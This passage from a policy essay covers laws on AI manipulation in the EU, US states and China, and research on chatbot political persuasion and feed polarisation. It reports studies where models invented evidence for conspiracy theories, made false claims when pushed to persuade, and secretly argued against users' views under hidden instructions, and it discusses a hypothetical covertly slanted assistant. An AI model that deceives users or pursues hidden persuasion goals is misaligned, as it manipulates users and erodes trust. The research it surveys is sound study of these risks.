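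The only gap it identified in the prohibitions concerned systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Article 5(1)(a) does not apply to these systems because, although they do terrible harm, they do not manipulate the victims into behaving in a harmful way.

The review is weak evidence that the ban on manipulation is adequate. Officials counted respondents who skipped the question about new prohibitions as satisfied with the current list. The OECD's database consists mainly of incidents that journalists have covered, so it could not include an assistant whose slant nobody had noticed. Most participating member states saw no need for changes, mainly because they had almost no experience of applying the rules. The European Commission says a fuller evaluation will be possible only once the prohibitions have applied for at least a year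 and common problems have begun to emerge. Its next annual assessment is due in 2026.

### The position at the end of 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, closed the gap on sexual images in July 2026 by adding two prohibitions to Article 5. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new wording, which covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person made without explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December, and neither concerns changing people's beliefs or votes.

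The Omnibus also postpones rules that could apply to the partisan assistant. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence an election or people's votes as high-risk, which means that they remain legal but have to meet strict requirements. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The delay is meant to give companies time to prepare with the help of technical standards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Even once the requirements apply, they may not cover an assistant whose slant is secret, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that companies seldom put a manipulative objective in their documentation.

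The Commission's guidelines on manipulation have not changed since February 2025. On 2 December 2026 it published draft guidelines on the two new bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, these complement the existing text. The requirement for material and significant effects on individuals therefore still stands.

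The prohibition on manipulation has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles assistants offered by the company that built the underlying model and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most other systems. The AI Office would therefore handle the partisan assistant if its developer had also built the model, and a national authority would handle it if the developer had adapted another company's model.

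National authorities can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The power to request documents matters most here, because a secret instruction to a chatbot is much easier to find in the company's files than in the chatbot's answers. But someone first has to suspect that the instruction exists. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain, though users of an assistant that seems neutral have no obvious reason to suspect one.

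No authority appears to have announced a fine or a finding under Article 5(1)(a) by early December 2026. Various websites describe fines for AI manipulation, but the Commission's announcements do not support these claims. The first real activity under the Act has concerned safety incidents at AI laboratories. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October on how the Commission would respond to them, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Four months is a short time for a complicated investigation, so the lack of announced cases is weak evidence about whether the ban can work. No court has yet ruled on what counts as significant harm or who the average individual is in a manipulation case.

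### Rules for risks to society

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These explicitly include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. Companies must consider how their recommender systems, advertising and content moderation contribute to these risks, as well as the risk that outsiders will exploit the service with fake or automated accounts. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as changing the ranking software. The Commission can fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

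An authority can apply Article 34 without showing that anyone was harmed, or even that anyone used a manipulative technique. A feed that set millions of people against one another as a side effect of maximising clicks could pose a systemic risk even if no single user suffered significant harm. In December 2024, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings to examine whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risk that people would manipulate its recommender system to influence the vote. Under Article 5(1)(a), officials would have had to start with what had happened to individual voters.

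These duties require companies to manage risks, but they do not prohibit any particular outcome. The company first assesses its own service and chooses the remedies, and the word "reasonable" leaves plenty of room for argument. Independent auditors check the company's work, and approved researchers can request platform data, but regulators have to show that the company did too little.

The duties also apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An assistant with 20 million would escape them. A larger one might escape too, because the Digital Services Act was written for services that publish their users' content or search the web, and an assistant that answers people privately may do neither. The position is clearer if the company builds the assistant into a platform or search engine that already falls under the rules. (The EU's voluntary code of practice for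 general-purpose models, which names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, comes at the problem from the developer's side.)

One rule in the same law, Article 25, is closer to a ban. It forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, whether or not this causes significant harm. The Commission applied the rule in December 2025 when it fined X €120 million, partly because people could buy a blue tick, which misled users about whether X had verified an account. But Article 25 covers the design of buttons, badges and menus on platforms, not an assistant's choice of facts.

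Political advertising law might cover the partisan assistant if the party had paid for the slant. An EU regulation that has applied in full since October 2025 requires political adverts to be labelled, and permits targeting people with their personal data only if they have given explicit consent. The European Commission thinks compliance will help keep such advertising within lawful persuasion. If the regulation applied, the developer would have to tell users about the payment, which would spoil the plan without making partisan assistants illegal. If the developer slanted the answers out of conviction, it might argue that they were not advertising.

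### Texas and California

American states have generally chosen narrower prohibitions than the EU. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. An earlier bill from December 2024 used wording close to the EU's on subliminal and manipulative techniques, but the legislature did not keep that wording.

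The Texas rule is easier to apply than the European one because investigators do not have to decide whether a technique bypassed someone's reasoning or measure how much it impaired a decision. They do have to prove intent, so the developer of a chatbot that learned from user ratings to encourage drug use would not be liable. The partisan assistant is legal under this rule, since voting for a party is neither harmful nor criminal. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation before a case begins.

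Since 2019, California has prohibited using an automated account to communicate with people in the state while misleading them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law does not prohibit the partisan assistant, because everyone knows that it is a machine and the deception concerns its aims. The accounts that the Zurich researchers ran on Reddit hid that language models wrote their comments, but they probably would not have broken the law either, because they were not selling anything or trying to swing an election.

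### China

Chinese law comes closest to treating influence over a population as a wrong in its own right. Under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, companies may not use their software to fake accounts, likes or shares, or to manipulate search results and trending lists to influence public opinion. They may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they must let users switch off personalised recommendations. Services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must also register their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments, so regulators examine their capacity to influence the public before anyone has misused it.

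In December 2025 the country's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and emotion. The draft would bar companies from making it a design goal to control users psychologically or make them dependent on the product. It would also bar them from using "emotional traps" to push people into unreasonable decisions. The draft defines what is banned by purpose and technique and, unlike Article 5(1)(a), has no general requirement of significant harm.

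A Chinese regulator could act against the partisan assistant without identifying any voter who was harmed. But the 2022 rules also order companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread what the authorities call positive energy. A regulator would be unlikely to act against an assistant that secretly selected facts in the government's favour, but could well act against one that openly criticised the government. The rules restrict private power over public opinion but leave the state's power intact, or even increase it. A government could use a ban on influencing society in the same way if the ban applied even where no manipulative technique was used.

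## How far can conversational AI change beliefs and behaviour?

Since 2025, researchers have found that when they pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, it changes more minds than adverts, canvassers or champion debaters do. Chatbots seem to have only a small influence on the politics of people who use them for their own purposes.

### Conversations that people agree to have

In the largest set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 participants. The average shift was about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to the Oxford researcher Felix Simon in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model.

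Voters also shifted during real election campaigns. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. More than 2,000 Americans took part and talked for about six minutes. The chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that this is roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger, at about 10 points. These figures measure changes in preference rather than votes, and someone whose rating of Harris rises from 20 to 24 will still vote for Trump.

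Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were still more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Adverts are fairly weak competition for conversational AI because they cannot reply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

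The researchers tried to get the best performance from the human persuaders. The best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
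| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. AI was also better at winning over people who began by opposing a proposal. After talking to AI, 48 per cent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people.

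The fourth study used real money, because changing a rating costs nothing. AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had collected more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Linch thinks the researchers overstate this result, because people may decide differently when more than a fraction of a pound is at stake. That seems right, since giving away part of an unexpected bonus is very different from setting up a monthly donation, and even more different from changing a vote.

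### Why a flood of facts persuades

In the 2025 experiments, the most effective instruction was to use as many facts as possible in the argument. The right instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent, and extra training aimed at persuasion raised it by up to 51 per cent. On a 10-point effect, those increases would add up to about 3 and 5 points. The model optimised most heavily for persuasion moved opponents by 25 points, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Using a bigger model made less difference. This matters for a ban because a campaign doesn't need an AI laboratory to write a good instruction.

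Instructions to use psychological tactics were less successful. The researchers told some models to appeal to people's own moral values, or to hold long, empathetic conversations to get people to reconsider. According to *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, these tactics did not make the AI especially persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that wherever they made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. David Rand of MIT, who worked on both this study and the one on elections, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making them up. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

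The 2026 experiments tested more directly whether volume matters. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Differences in the number of claims made accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the figure fell to 75 per cent, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims, and their sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

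This doesn't prove that the facts persuaded people. The limit changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, and a correlation across 13 averages is a weak test of cause. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims would work better. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

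A regulator would need to know whether people are weighing true claims, which is persuasion, or are only impressed by how many there are, which is much closer to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it.

### The dispute over personalisation

The evidence so far mostly contradicts the common expectation that AI would be persuasive because it could tailor its arguments to each voter. In some of the 2025 experiments, researchers gave the models people's political views, age, gender or party, and this information made a measurable but very small difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two online experiments on the same question. Neither customised messages nor conversations worked better than one basic argument (Petrova, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, 2026).

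The two teams disagree about the value of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found it about 50% more effective than a written message. Both teams agree that a short profile of the voter adds little.

A short profile may be a poor substitute for the information a personal assistant gathers about its user. After a year of daily use, that might include a recent job loss and whose advice the user trusts, and users might trust the assistant more than they would a stranger. Nobody has yet tested how persuasive an assistant is after such long use. Experiments with a few demographic details show that crude targeting is overrated, but they can't rule out a larger effect from an assistant someone has used for a long time.

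### Arguing for things that are false

Most of these experiments mainly measure persuasion. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and they could question what it told them. But there was also some deception. The models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, and political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned of AI "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

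Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied deception directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to lie. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The researchers corrected the false claims afterwards.

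| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (0–100 scale) | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

On average, the model promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, though debunking produced more very large changes of mind. Its normal safeguards made almost no difference. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the arguments as stronger than did people who heard the case against one. In the first experiment, they also came away trusting AI more. The public therefore can't be relied on to penalise a deceptive chatbot.

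The instruction to be accurate cut the promotional effect by roughly two thirds. In about 15 per cent of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it still raised belief by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Researchers call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It is manipulation under most of the definitions, and a law that prohibited only false statements would not cover it.

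In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested newer models with their ordinary safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite the instruction, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, but in early 2026 most had not.

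Claude had the largest effect although 41 per cent of its claims were false, compared with 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini. Ranking the models by their share of false claims would therefore have put them in the wrong order of effect. This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not consistently predict how well it succeeds.

The damage was also easy to repair in the laboratory. After GPT-4o without safeguards had raised belief by 13.6 points, a second conversation that corrected its false claims left people nearly 6 points more sceptical than at the start. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers knew exactly which false claims each person had heard because they had the transcript, which nobody would normally have outside an experiment.

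In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking made them much less willing to share posts supporting the theory. Promotion had little effect on what they would share, even though it changed their private beliefs about as much as debunking did. A false belief picked up from a chatbot may therefore spread less than the number of people who hold it would suggest.

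### How long the effects last

In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to AI did not give detectably more than the control group.

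Changes in belief about conspiracy theories may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the reduction was still there two months later. People may retain a specific correction, such as an explanation of why aircraft leave trails, more easily than a general feeling about a policy.

These effects all faded more slowly than the effect of television adverts in Gerber and colleagues' Texas experiment, which almost vanished within two weeks. Their persistence also helps to answer the common suspicion that participants in survey experiments tell researchers what they want to hear, since politeness is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 2 points months later. The effect of talking to the same persuasive assistant every week for a year is still unknown.

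### A hidden goal in ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, reports the best test so far of a chatbot that people use for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight more weeks.

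The first group's assistant received an extra instruction, under the heading "Private confidential goals", to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. It was to do this only if there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The second and third groups had a normal assistant. At the end, members of the third group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

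The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far as the eight weeks of stealth persuasion (0.034). The researchers also treated one survey question as a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The open conversation moved that vote by 21 percentage points, while stealth persuasion moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to +3.7 points.

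The open conversation is persuasion, because people could see the chatbot's aim. The stealth condition, like the referendum chatbot, is manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account. It was mild, because users could see and question each argument and had agreed at the start that they might see persuasive information.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the first group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not heard about it once. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered it.

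But this explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for people who never heard the argument doubled the estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as users with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words of argument in the open conversation.

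An earlier test in the same project is more worrying. The researchers secretly instructed some assistants to present social media in a positive light, then paid all participants to discuss the subject. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the stealth effect, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore shift attitudes reasonably well once people are discussing the subject.

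Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased or to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and they were less keen to recommend it or keep using it. But they didn't use it less during the experiment, and they trusted it as much as the control group did. So a company that slanted its assistant this gently might lose some goodwill, but there is little sign that users would leave in large numbers.

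### Phone calls and campaign texts

Chatbots can also start conversations with voters. In 2025 Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and his colleagues had AI callers phone about 4,300 American adults, according to Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls* (2026). Each caller argued about spending on either defence or aid to the poor. Each call lasted two to three minutes and used GPT-4o with one of 14 artificial voices, according to the Russian newspaper Век in *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026).

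On average, people moved towards the caller's position, and they moved further on defence than on aid. Whether the voice sounded male or female made no meaningful difference overall. The experiment was designed to compare voices, so it is weaker evidence of how far AI calls can shift opinion. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, so this too was open persuasion. They had also signed up for a study, whereas someone who gets an unexpected call can hang up.

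Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters who had not signed up. Campaigns use the chatbots to find out what voters care about as well as to change their minds. The software works from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, used it even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

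*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, reports that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay engaged that long. Even if all 1,700 shifted as much as people did in the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters. The real number would almost certainly be lower, because for most people party loyalty is harder to change than their view of basic income.

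Finding willing listeners also costs money. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving. Campaigns that use AI this way may also lose goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain judged political outreach less favourably when it tried to persuade them and when it used AI.

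Some companies train campaign texting bots to sound like the candidate, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The texts are persuasion if the voter knows they come from software, because she can then weigh their arguments. If the campaign lets her think the candidate is typing, it is deceiving her, and in California it might break the law on automated accounts.

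### Is attention the bottleneck?

Tadepalli thinks the experiments show AI persuading people under unusually easy conditions. Participants volunteer their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views very strongly. A real canvasser has to stop people from shutting the door. Simon agrees that getting someone's attention is harder than making a good argument, and adds that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, puts current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, an estimate well below the experimental results.

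The response rate Tadepalli reports from the midterms is informative, though it comes from one campaign. His argument from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But these were adverts, not conversations. Many other things can also make polls wrong, and the Republicans might have done worse without the adverts.

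The field experiment supports a more precise version of the argument. Participants gave the assistant plenty of attention, since they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but they gave little to the subject. According to Anthropic figures quoted by the researchers, elections or voting came up in only 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 per cent.

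Those small shares are of conversations rather than people. If election questions were spread evenly among users, someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks, or 80 in total, would have about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.9949⁸⁰) of discussing an election at least once. That estimate is probably too high, because the questions are likely to be concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose minds are hard to change. A company with a very popular assistant would still have many opportunities to influence users.

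The field experiment also covered only one policy and one assistant. The policy, basic income, probably made persuasion easier, partly because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. Abortion, by contrast, came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations. However, a company that wanted to help a party could slant its assistant's answers whenever users asked about rents, crime, hospitals or tax. The researchers reply that slanting so many answers would give outside auditors more chances to notice, but that depends on outside audits taking place.

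The assistant was also deliberately restrained. A determined company could probably strengthen the effect by letting it argue at greater length, or by using the extra training that worked well in the 2025 experiments. A more forceful assistant would be easier to detect, but training might make a short answer more persuasive without making it look any different.

Experiments may also underestimate AI because researchers have to behave ethically. Linch notes that the University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview, which invented personal histories, did better than about 98 per cent of human users. In an earlier OpenAI test, people rated GPT-4o's written arguments for the same kind of debate, and the model reached only about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so dishonesty may not explain the gap. The forum's users had asked strangers to change their minds, so the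 researchers didn't have to win their attention.

Getting people's attention may become less of an obstacle as they rely on assistants for more of their decisions. The participants in the field experiment had used theirs for only a month before the stealth instruction began. Someone who lets an assistant choose her news, summarise her letters and explain the ballot paper gives it her attention on subjects where a hidden slant would matter. The social media test suggests that the slant could then have a real effect, though probably a smaller one than an open, full-length argument.

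## Do recommender systems damage social cohesion?

People open their social media feeds by choice, often several times a day, so a recommender system gets their attention more easily than a chatbot does. On some platforms, ranking posts by engagement exposes users to more hostile political content than putting the newest posts first. Experiments in the United States suggest that such content makes people like their political opponents slightly less, although several of the largest found no effect on attitudes. None of these experiments directly tested whether feeds manipulate people.

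### How ranking by engagement can favour hostility

An engagement-ranked feed sorts posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted chance of one kind of reaction and wᵢ is its weight. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet, retweeting it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

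Suppose a user has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post about a new bridge and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For a post that calls the other party traitors, both chances are 4 per cent. If a like counts as 1 and any reply, furious or grateful, counts as 10, the bridge post scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and the insulting post scores 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44. The insulting post ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it, and it would still rank first if a reply counted for only half as much as a like.

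It is less certain that hostile posts get more reactions. Earlier studies of Twitter found that they did, but those studies did not account for some users choosing to follow angry accounts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X got more reactions than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts participants saw were hostile, so a feed could spread hostility just by showing people more politics.

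### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each one they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more animosity towards political opponents (by 0.24). Users also said the ranked political tweets left them feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. The accounts users chose to follow cannot explain these differences, because both feeds reflected the same choices.

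Users rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall than the chronological one (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what users said they valued.

Ranking by what users say they want might not help much either. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each feed from the tweets that its user had asked to see more of. The new feeds contained less anger and less hostility, but nearly all the hostility that disappeared had been aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. (The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and a platform could probably find more civil posts from the other side.)

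This is good evidence about what Twitter showed people in early 2023, but weaker evidence about attitudes, because users reported their feelings straight after each tweet and those feelings may have faded within minutes.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

To find out whether feeds change attitudes, researchers have to change people's feeds over a period of time. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics do this around the 2020 American presidential election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and left the rest on the normal one. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

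*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants with the normal feed spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average monthly user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, so the chronological feed cut daily use by about a fifth. The chronological group saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook they also saw almost half as much uncivil content. Their affective polarisation, views on issues and political knowledge still did not change significantly.

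*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular theory that feeds divide people by showing them mostly content from their own side. The median American user got about half of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15 per cent from the other side. Only one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. For three months, the researchers cut like-minded content from about 54 to 36 per cent of the feed, and posts from sources that leaned neither way filled most of the gap. Among 23,377 participants, they found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

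Other experiments in the same project had similar results. One group of users saw no reshared posts for three months, and Iyer reports no significant difference in their polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that removing political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

For *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues removed posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. This cut users' exposure to those sources by about 70 per cent but did not measurably change their beliefs or attitudes. In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, points out that the average Facebook user lost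 only about three posts out of 250 a day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checkers had caught it publishing misinformation twice. Nearly 80 per cent of the content from these sources went to 23 per cent of accounts. The researchers found no effect on heavy consumers either, but those estimates are less precise.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that three common beliefs in public debate are mistaken and not supported by research: that the typical user sees a lot of harmful material, that ranking software is mostly to blame when users do see it, and that social media is one of the main causes of problems such as polarisation. The Meta experiments are consistent with this view, but they have a weakness that the researchers did not report at the time.

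### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's news feed, which it called "break-glass" measures. They were meant to slow the spread of viral content and tighten the moderation of inflammatory posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. Meta made these changes in the middle of the experiments, so they altered the feed that Guess and colleagues used as the normal one for comparison.

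*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used separate Facebook data to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. From 3 November, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which made the algorithm seem to protect users from it. Bagchi and colleagues think the measures may account for a considerable part of that difference.

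As a rough calculation, suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.76), about half the observed difference. This probably overcorrects, because the drop began about six weeks into the three-month experiment.

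The consequences for attitudes are harder to work out. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm makes people more hostile, an experiment that compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean algorithmic one could have missed that effect. The original researchers published a reply, according to Courthouse News. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the research team had not discussed them widely. Wagner had already described the project's arrangement with Meta as "independence by permission", although he considered the studies rigorous.

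### Changing feeds without the platform's help

Researchers have since found ways to run experiments without a platform's cooperation. For a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered X's feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and dislike of the other party's supporters. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

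The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. Some saw about 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than a control group, and afterwards rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Others saw 23 per cent more hostile posts than their control group and rated the other party's supporters 2.5 degrees colder. Given the wide margins of error, the true increase in warmth could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, and the true decrease from 0.2 to 4.8.

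Three quarters of the participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers expected. The posts' effects on anger and sadness had gone by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth only once after the experiment, the next day, so nobody knows how long that change lasted.

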